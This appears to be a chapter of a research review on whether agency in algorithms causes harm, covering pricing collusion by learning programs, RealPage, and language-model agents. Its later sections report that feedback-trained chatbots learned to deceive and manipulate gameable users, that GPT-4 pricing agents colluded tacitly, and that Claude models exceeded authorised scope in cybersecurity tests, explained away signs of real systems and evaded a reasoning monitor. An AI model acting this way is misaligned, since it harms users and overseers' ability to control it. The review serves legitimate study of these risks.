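A bad objective could explain part of the harm in every recommender case, because engagement is a poor proxy for what users want. That explanation is weaker for pricing software, because a company that tells a program to earn profit has given it the company's actual goal. Most firms pursue profit without doing customers much harm, because competitors undercut them. If learning programs stop undercutting one another, customers pay more because of a strategy that nobody programmed.

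Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by responding to price cuts in ways that make them unprofitable. Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements, so it might not cover programs that reached the same result by trial and error.

### How Q-learning works

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can meet and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates one cell:

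new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how far the latest result moves the estimate. The discount factor, δ, sets how much the next period's profit counts compared with this period's. A program with a δ of zero is myopic, meaning it counts only this period's profit.

Suppose two firms can each charge a competitive price of 1.473 or a monopoly price of 1.925. In den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel's *Artificial Collusion* (2022), each firm earns 0.3375 a period if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low one. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 0.3679. Suppose also that the learning rate α is 0.15, the discount factor δ is 0.95, both firms charged the high price last time, and the program's estimated value for each price is 6.00.

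If the program cuts its price, it earns 0.3679 and ends up in a situation where its best estimate is only 5.00, because its rival has tended to respond with low prices. The estimate for cutting becomes 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.3679 + 0.95 × 5.00) = 5.87. If the program keeps its price high and the rival does too, the estimate for staying high becomes 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.01. Cutting now has the lower estimate, even though it earned more immediately. A myopic program would count only the immediate profits and learn to cut.

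The program also has to try prices that look worse, or it can't learn whether they are. In the usual design, it chooses prices at random at first and does so less often over time.

### High prices in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known experiment. Two programs sold similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit, and chose among 15 prices from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. Each program could react to both firms' prices in the previous period. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each program's table had 3,375 cells, one for each price it could choose after each pair. The programs could not communicate and had no information about demand.

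Prices nearly always settled above the competitive level. When both programs ended on the same price, the most common one was 1.78, about 21 percent above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues measure profit gain on a scale where 0 percent means firms earn competitive profits and 100 percent means they earn monopoly profits. In their main experiment the gain was 85 percent, so each firm earned about 44 percent more than it would have under competition.

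| Version of the market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms, main experiment | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms with 100 possible prices | 70% |
| Two firms with a discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

The results for three and four firms are striking because people find it hard to collude tacitly in groups of that size. A 2013 review of laboratory experiments, which Calvano and colleagues quote, found that human sellers often did so in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups, though some later experiments found more cooperation.

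To see what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In one example, the other program responded by cutting its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profits by 3 to 4 percent in that example, and such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Calvano and colleagues call the other program's response punishment. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, and they think a system simply drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to do that.

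The last row of the table is the most useful for judging agency. The programs had the same task and freedom to set prices but gave much less weight to the future, and most of the extra profit disappeared. The coarse list of prices alone could produce a gain of about 12 percent. Programs with no memory of past prices also set nearly competitive prices. In this market, the programs that looked further ahead did more harm. However, the gain rose slightly again when programs gave the future even less weight, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.

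### The objection that learning takes too long

At a typical setting, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle down. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years.

Den Boer and colleagues make the objection more precise. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods add less than 0.1 percent to the total a firm is trying to maximise. During those 165 periods, the programs choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn more than competitive profits, but only because the researchers gave them a list of prices mostly above the competitive level. If the list were centred on the competitive price, choosing at random would earn over a fifth less than competing. Raising the discount factor gives later profits more weight, but den Boer and colleagues found that in a version with only two prices, collusive strategies disappeared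 as the discount factor approached one.

This is a good reason to doubt that a firm would choose Q-learning in order to collude, but a weaker reason to doubt the harm, because customers would pay the high prices even if the firm had discounted the resulting profits to nothing. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both firms must start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings and price lists, and suggests that this much coordination would itself require an agreement.

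Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem of training time in their original article and suggested that firms could train their software in simulation first. To test how much of the learning would carry over, they matched each trained program with a new competitor. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance would therefore help, but the programs would still need tens of thousands of periods of training with their actual competitors.

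### Whether the programs learned a strategy or failed to learn

Prices can also stay high because a program never learns that undercutting is more profitable. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) gives a simple example in which two Q-learners choose between cooperating and competing and have no memory, so neither can punish the other. If they stop experimenting too soon, a few lucky results can lead both to estimate that cooperation earns more, and they never try competing often enough to correct that estimate. In simulated markets, programs that experimented more during training cooperated less.

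In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2023) had already responded to similar findings by other economists, arguing that both happen, depending on how the programs experiment. They ran memoryless programs in a market where the unit cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. With random experimentation, prices almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Some other researchers start every estimate very high, so that a program moves on to another price when the current one earns less than estimated. Under that method, prices stayed well above cost, even when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. Calvano and colleagues call this collusion spurious, and call collusion genuine when patient programs with a memory learn to respond to price cuts.

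Whether the collusion is genuine or spurious matters for the claim that agency causes harm. Planning ahead contributes to the harm if the collusion is genuine. If it is spurious, a program that doesn't plan ahead can do the same damage by learning badly, and making it more capable might reduce the harm.

The most thorough check so far favours neither side completely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and then froze them, so that no further learning could blur the results. Prices again ended about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But the response looked much less like a threat when they tested it in other ways:

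- When they forced one program to raise its price, the other also dropped its own, in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same prices or cycle of prices from every possible starting point, whatever had disturbed them.
- A program that had planned perfectly against its partner's fixed responses could have raised its profits by 17.5 percent on average, usually by doing something other than a single cut.

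They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the strategies that would beat their partners. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the available gain shrank to 10.4 percent. Five pairs is a small sample, and all 1,024 pairs in the main study trained for a fixed 2 million periods, whether or not their strategies had stabilised.

The first of these results isn't decisive, because textbook punishment strategies also respond to price rises, as Calvano and colleagues had already noted in 2023. The 17.5 percent is harder to dismiss, because a punishment that leaves a defector so much profit does little to deter defection. Other recent work also casts doubt on the need for threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) disputes the view that a program must be a poor one if it reaches high prices without threats. *Learning to Charge More* (2025)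 derives the conditions under which Q-learning firms become locked into high prices once they stop experimenting, and a lower bound on the probability that this happens.

Learning still produced high prices in every replication, though nobody had specified them. The dispute is about how much foresight was involved, and the frozen programs seem to have had less than the original article implied.

Researchers also disagree about whether more advanced algorithms would collude. Abada and colleagues found that learners built from neural networks did not cooperate, and that they earned more than Q-learners when matched against them. A profit-seeking manager would then have a reason to buy the program that competes, and Abada and colleagues suggest that choosing an overly simple one might itself be a sign of tacit collusion. But Calvano and colleagues' 2023 article cites work by Kevin Frick in which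 a similar family of algorithms learned to collude, and did so much faster than Q-learning. Both results come from simulated markets with different rules, so neither shows how real prices would respond.

### Petrol stations in Germany

There is little sign that the simulated programs resemble those in use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly important or widespread in commercial pricing. Field data are therefore essential, even if they reveal less about the mechanism.

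The main field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record shows which of them bought it. The researchers therefore looked for abrupt, lasting changes in each station's pricing behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread, so the researchers treated the stations that showed them as adopters.

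Stations might have bought the software for reasons that also affected their profits. For example, a manager might have adopted it because a new housing estate was about to bring in more drivers. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which make a station more likely to adopt but should have little to do with any one local market. This works unless headquarters introduced other changes at the same time.

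In their 2020 working paper, Assad and co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs, by 9 percent on average. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. The percentage increase in the price drivers pay would be smaller, because the margin is only part of that price. If a station had been making 8 cents a litre, a 28 percent rise in its margin would add a little over 2 cents.

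The two-station markets help rule out innocent explanations. If the software only predicted demand better, it should also help a station that adopts it alone or has no competitor. An increase that appears only when both competitors use the software suggests that they are competing less.

The finding does not show that the software learned to discourage price cuts, because two programs with a fixed rule to match any cut within minutes would also remove most of the reason for cutting. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses another possibility, in which competitors buy from the same supplier and it becomes a hub that coordinates them. Investigators would need the software itself to tell these explanations apart. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition authorities could demand the software and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which they could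 never do with a human manager.

### Learning traders

The long training is less of an obstacle in finance, where programs can complete millions of interactions in days. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators who have private information about what an asset is worth. Each gains by trading on it, but heavy trading moves the price and reveals the information to everyone. The speculators would earn the most as a group if they all traded cautiously, but each could gain by trading a little more than the others.

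Speculators that used reinforcement learning came to share the larger profits without any agreement or communication. Dou and colleagues found two routes to this result. In one, which resembles punishment, the programs treat a large enough price move as a sign of aggressive trading and trade aggressively in response. This works when few random trades obscure the signal and when many other investors pay little attention to information, so that prices don't already reflect everything the speculators know.

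Under other conditions, the programs reached high profits through what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. A program tries an aggressive trade, loses money because of random price movements, and drops that strategy too early. If all the programs do this, they all become cautious, and each earns more than it would if the others had learned properly. In another version of the paper, the researchers describe the joint effect as "both artificial intelligence and stupidity" and report that prices could become less informative and markets less liquid.

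Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the researchers themselves say was absent. He has a point about the word, and it could matter in court, but other investors in the model lose either way. A stronger reservation is that this is again a simulation. It makes the Bank of England committee's warning about models that learn to profit from stress more plausible, but it doesn't show that this has happened in a real market.

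The two routes have opposite implications for a regulator. Reducing a program's agency would help with the first, because a program with a poorer memory or a shorter horizon could not use it. The second results from a defect in learning, so a program that explored more thoroughly would probably avoid it.

### RealPage and shared rent data

RealPage sells landlords the rent-setting software that Chan and colleagues cited, which recommends a rent for each flat. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their agreed rents and lease terms, and that the software used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them.

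The complaint also described choices that people at RealPage had made about the product. Landlords could set it to accept recommendations automatically, while rejecting one took more effort. Built-in limits made it easier for recommended rents to go up than down. RealPage's advisers encouraged landlords to follow the recommendations. The company denied breaking the law and said its customers were free to set any rent they liked.

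The department and RealPage agreed on a settlement in November 2025, without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when it calculates rents, and to train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that held back rent cuts, and to accept a monitor. It can still sell software that learns from data and recommends rents.

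The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim calculated that coordination through pricing software added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost at about $70 a month, but the council was part of the administration that was suing the company. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition, and no court tested either in the federal case. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords who used the software lowered rents more readily in a weak market, so a rise in a strong market is not by itself proof of coordination.

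Most of the alleged harm seems to come from human design. A fixed formula applied to the same private data, with the same obstacles to lowering rents, could also have coordinated landlords. A learning program with only public information and one landlord's own records would have lacked the main means of coordination alleged in the complaint. Learning may have made the recommendations more accurate and therefore more tempting to follow, but nobody has measured this effect separately. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes a US Federal Trade Commission brief that treats the arrangement similarly, arguing that existing rules already cover competitors who use the same outside algorithm or agree on its settings.

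The case supports Chan and colleagues' point about small decisions adding up, but it is the weakest evidence about agency in this group.

### Grading the learning systems

Most of the grades for the German software are unknown because researchers saw only prices. The grades for RealPage are based on the government's allegations and the company's description of its product.

| Characteristic | Simulated price-setters and traders | German petrol software | RealPage |
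|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High: people supplied only a goal | Unknown | Medium: models supplied estimates within rules that people wrote |
| Directness of impact | High: nobody approved a price or trade | Probably high: stations changed prices often | Medium: landlords could refuse, but some accepted automatically |
| Goal-directedness | High: they chose whatever had the highest estimated profit | Unknown | Medium or high: it aimed to increase landlords' revenue |
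| Long-term planning | High in the main experiments, low in the myopic versions | Unknown | Unknown |

In one respect, the simulations are stronger evidence for the agency claim than the Flash Crash or the feed experiments, because nobody wrote a pricing rule or chose a perverse target in the simulated markets, and no missing limit or ignored alarm explains the outcome. The 2010 sell program, by contrast, followed a rule that people had written, and Facebook's engineers chose the weights that rewarded angry comments. Underspecification was necessary for the harm to arise this way, and planning was also necessary in the main experiments by Calvano and colleagues.

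Profit leaves out the interests of customers, so a critic could still blame the objective. But every competing firm has the same objective, and competition normally keeps the damage small. A program that gave weight to what customers paid might well set lower prices, though few companies would install it. A more practical remedy is oversight, in which authorities could test programs together before firms used them, or watch for margins that rise only after all competitors have adopted such programs.

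The evidence is weaker in other respects. The experiments that isolate learning did not involve real markets or people, as the crashes and the feed trials did. The German study found what looks like real harm but can't connect it to learning, and the RealPage case points mainly to shared data as the cause. Even in simulation, harm does not rise steadily with agency. Algorithms that looked further ahead raised prices in one set of experiments, but more thorough exploration lowered them in another, and researchers have found more advanced learners both competing and colluding.

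## Carrying the evidence over to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program built around a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. Given a task in ordinary words, it works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. Such agents had barely appeared when Chan and colleagues wrote their paper. They mentioned AutoGPT, which made a series of calls to OpenAI's GPT-4 to complete a task on someone's computer, and they expected later systems to be noticeably more agentic.

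People who cite recommender feeds, algorithmic rent-setting and trading crashes usually want to predict what language-model agents will do. The prediction is sound only if these agents share whatever made the older systems harmful. Researchers have now studied language models enough to check parts of the prediction.

### Grading a feed, a sell program and an agent

| Characteristic | Click-sorting feed | 2010 sell program | Language-model agent |
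|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Medium: engineers wrote the sorting rule, but a model learned what attracts clicks | Low: people wrote every rule | High: a person states the task and the agent finds the steps |
| Directness of impact | High: nobody checks the order of posts | High: nobody approved individual orders | Low to high: some users approve each action and others approve none |
| Goal-directedness | High: it sorts posts by predicted clicks | Medium: a formula tracked a share of volume | Medium or high: it pursues a task, which may or may not have a measurable result |
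| Long-term planning | Low: each prediction concerns the next click | Medium: a fixed total linked the sales | Medium or high: it links many steps, sometimes over hours |

An agent that acts without approval grades at least as high as the sell program on every characteristic, so it has more agency. If the agent's task has no measurable result, however, the feed is more goal-directed, and the two can't be ranked. Some of the experiments below also tested chatbots that could only talk, so those experiments are partial evidence about agents.

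### Which features carry over

The evidence about scale applies easily to language-model agents, because a company can change a chatbot's instructions for millions of users at once, much as Facebook could change the weight of an angry reaction. The evidence about proxies applies too, since a company that trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings uses approval as a proxy for good advice.

Speed matters for language models, as it did at Knight Capital, though they are far slower than trading programs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Much of the advantage came from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that the researchers had limited to human speed and message length.

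However, faster software is not always worse. Frazier quotes a finding about US share prices after the central bank publishes its meeting minutes. Since language models arrived in 2017, price movements in the first 15 seconds have agreed more consistently with the direction of prices 15 minutes later. He takes this to show how quickly algorithms can steer a market, but it also suggests that they now read the minutes more accurately.

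Language-model agents lack two features of the older systems. The first is a fixed set of actions. The sell program could only sell futures contracts, and a feed can only choose and order posts, so engineers could list everything that either might do. This made it easy to write limits, such as a minimum price or a maximum position. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can write new software or open accounts, and no single numerical limit covers everything it can do.

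The second is a narrow goal that someone wrote down. Facebook's engineers could look up how much weight their ranking algorithm gave a comment. A language-model agent's behaviour depends partly on its instructions and partly on what it learned in training, which nobody can look up that way.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to exploit the people who rate it. They took a small model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in four settings:

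- As a therapist, it encouraged violence or drug use when users wanted to hear that.
- As a booking assistant, it said that a failed booking had succeeded.
- As an adviser, it left out the drawbacks of a harmful choice that the user was considering.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed with them however extreme their views were.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them.

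A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 2 percent of users are gameable and approve only of harmful replies, while everyone else approves only of good advice. A model that always gives good advice wins approval in 98 percent of conversations, and one that always gives harmful replies wins it in 2 percent. A model that tells the users apart can win approval every time, so training favors it. A tester who read 50 random conversations with that model would have a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no harmful replies. In the actual experiment, the trained model scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

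The harm did not require much planning. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and training over up to 10 steps did not significantly increase harmful behaviour. The researchers attribute this to unstable training and expect longer horizons to become more dangerous as methods improve. For now, the result is weaker evidence that planning drives manipulation than the recommender simulations provided.

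The ratings mattered much more. The model had behaved well in almost every case before this training, and it still did afterwards with users who rewarded good advice. A better objective would probably have prevented most of the harm without making the model less agentic.

Oversight during training worked less well. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but it began talking users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75 percent of the data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's test scores, so a company relying on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

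All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. Micah Carroll, who co-led the study, also led the earlier work on preference shifts in simulated recommenders and is one of Chan's co-authors, so these sources for the same worry are not independent. The researchers cite separate work in which language models learned to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. The stakes there were lower, but the result suggests that the mechanism does not depend on the simulation.

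### Pricing agents that skip the long training

Critics objected that the Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment learned too slowly to matter. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put language models into the same simulated market. Two GPT-4 agents each had to maximise a firm's long-run profit. They could not communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was also a program.

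Prices were above the competitive level within 300 periods. If the agents changed prices every five minutes, that would take 25 hours, compared with about eight years for the Q-learning programs. The objection about training time therefore does not apply to language models, which are already trained when they are put to use. In a later version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the result also holds for the much newer GPT-5.2.

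The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets gave long-run profit top priority, but one repeated that point while the other added a hint that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Without the hint, prices were substantially higher and total profits came close to those of a monopoly. When asked, agents without the hint also said that lower prices sell more, so they already knew this and the hint only changed what they emphasised. A regulator would struggle to ban instructions for leaving out a sentence about undercutting, although it can ban a rule that matches competitors' prices.

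Fish and colleagues also changed one factor at a time. They returned to an early point in each run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that worries about retaliation helped keep prices up, though it does not show where in training the model acquired them.

Underspecification contributed to the harm here, since nobody told the agents to keep prices high. The evidence that planning contributed is weaker. Calvano and colleagues removed most of the extra profit by making their programs give less weight to future profit, whereas the language models still charged high prices when instructed to do the same. But a written instruction may change that weight much less than changing a number in a formula does.

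Other experiments suggest concerns beyond prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model firms with memory divided several products between them, each specialising, without communicating directly. All of these experiments took place in simulated markets. Fish and colleagues mention that several airlines have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, and that markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing, but neither fact shows that language models raised prices in real markets.

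### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best field evidence on language models concerns persuasion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited US voters to use it. After a four-week introduction, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

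| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words about the policy in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

The figures in brackets are 95 percent intervals. The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the policy. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the policy, although the researchers had added features to the site to steer people towards economic topics. This limited exposure explains only a small part of the gap, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 even among the people the covert arguments reached.

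The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterward. Among people who had given the covert chatbot an opening in the day before the survey, the effect was about 0.1, three times the overall figure. Part of the gap may be due to opinions drifting back.

Users in the covert persuasion group were also more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need to argue more openly to have a large effect, which would make it easier to catch. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not appeared in the real world.

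As evidence about agency, the experiment shows how much opinion moves but not what an agent might learn to do, because people wrote the instruction to persuade and nobody trained the chatbot to win users over across eight weeks. The experiment also tested a subject that users seldom raised. The users most at risk in the simulated therapy sessions brought up their own problems, so a chatbot would have chances to influence them.

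Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could strengthen or weaken participants' belief. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories, although they could still talk as freely and for as long as before. This instruction is close to improving the models' objective without changing their agency.

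### Unintended actions on real systems

Researchers told the persuasive chatbots what to argue, but the AI company Anthropic has reported cases in which its Claude models did things nobody had asked for. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

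The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed the setup: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." Anthropic had said something similar in July but withdrew much of that account in its September report. The report found that the models tended to discount evidence that the systems were real and continued their tasks even when this could cause harm. When Anthropic reran the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

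A separate case also makes it hard to blame the misconfiguration alone. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in its own test, but the model still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes behaviour such as working around a restriction or submitting a form on a real website. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe and says they had minimal impact.

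The three counterfactual histories from the earlier test apply here as well:

- **Less agency:** The models in the September report worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time with nobody approving their actions. A person who checked each one would very probably have stopped the harm, and unlike at Knight Capital there was time to do so. More specific instructions might have helped too, since none of them said which systems were in bounds. One model went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
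- **A better objective:** The models pursued the task they had, but gave too little weight to harm along the way. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models about 30 percent. If the newer models are equally agentic, which seems likely, training can reduce the harm without reducing agency. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulation reflects real behaviour.
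- **Stronger oversight:** Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, and that its new blocking software would catch such behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst case because the reasoning described everything as simulated.

The harm therefore required directness of impact, and underspecification probably contributed. This is stronger evidence about agency than the 2010 crash, because the language models had evidence that they should stop and explained it away. The sell program in the crash kept selling because its rule took no account of how many buyers were left.

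The evidence still has limits. Anthropic was investigating its own products, although it has given the outside evaluator METR access to conduct a separate investigation. The models in the tests were also asked to attack something, with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, but it looked closely only at the 9.2 million that showed enough signs of internet access. Neither that search nor the British figure of 9 in 43 shows how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

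### An early form of the problem or a loose analogy

The best evidence that the older cases are an early form of the same problem comes from studies that changed the software and kept the setting. Fish and colleagues got high prices from language models in the same market where Q-learning had produced them. Training a language model on approval repeats the mistake of training a recommender on clicks, except that the model can say anything instead of choosing among existing posts. Oversight also failed in similar ways. Knight's staff mistakenly thought their controls met the rules, and the people who built Anthropic's tests mistakenly thought they had cut off the internet.

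The opposing view is that the older cases are a loose analogy and are no longer needed. A formula that sold 9 percent of trading volume has little in common with a model that misreads evidence to finish a task. Anyone who wants to show that an agent can act harmfully without being told to can now cite agents that have done so. An argument based on the 2010 crash is open to the objection that people wrote the rule the formula followed.

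For the behaviour of a single agent, the second view is more convincing. But the incidents Anthropic reported were few and quickly harmed particular organisations, whereas Chan and colleagues were mainly worried about harm that spreads through a society and appears late. The only long field experiment on language models described here found a small effect on one policy, and Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 that a system isn't safe just because a small study found no harm. Researchers still have to rely on feeds, trading and rents for evidence of how harm spreads among millions of users or through a whole market, and those are the cases where agency is hardest to separate from the choices people made.
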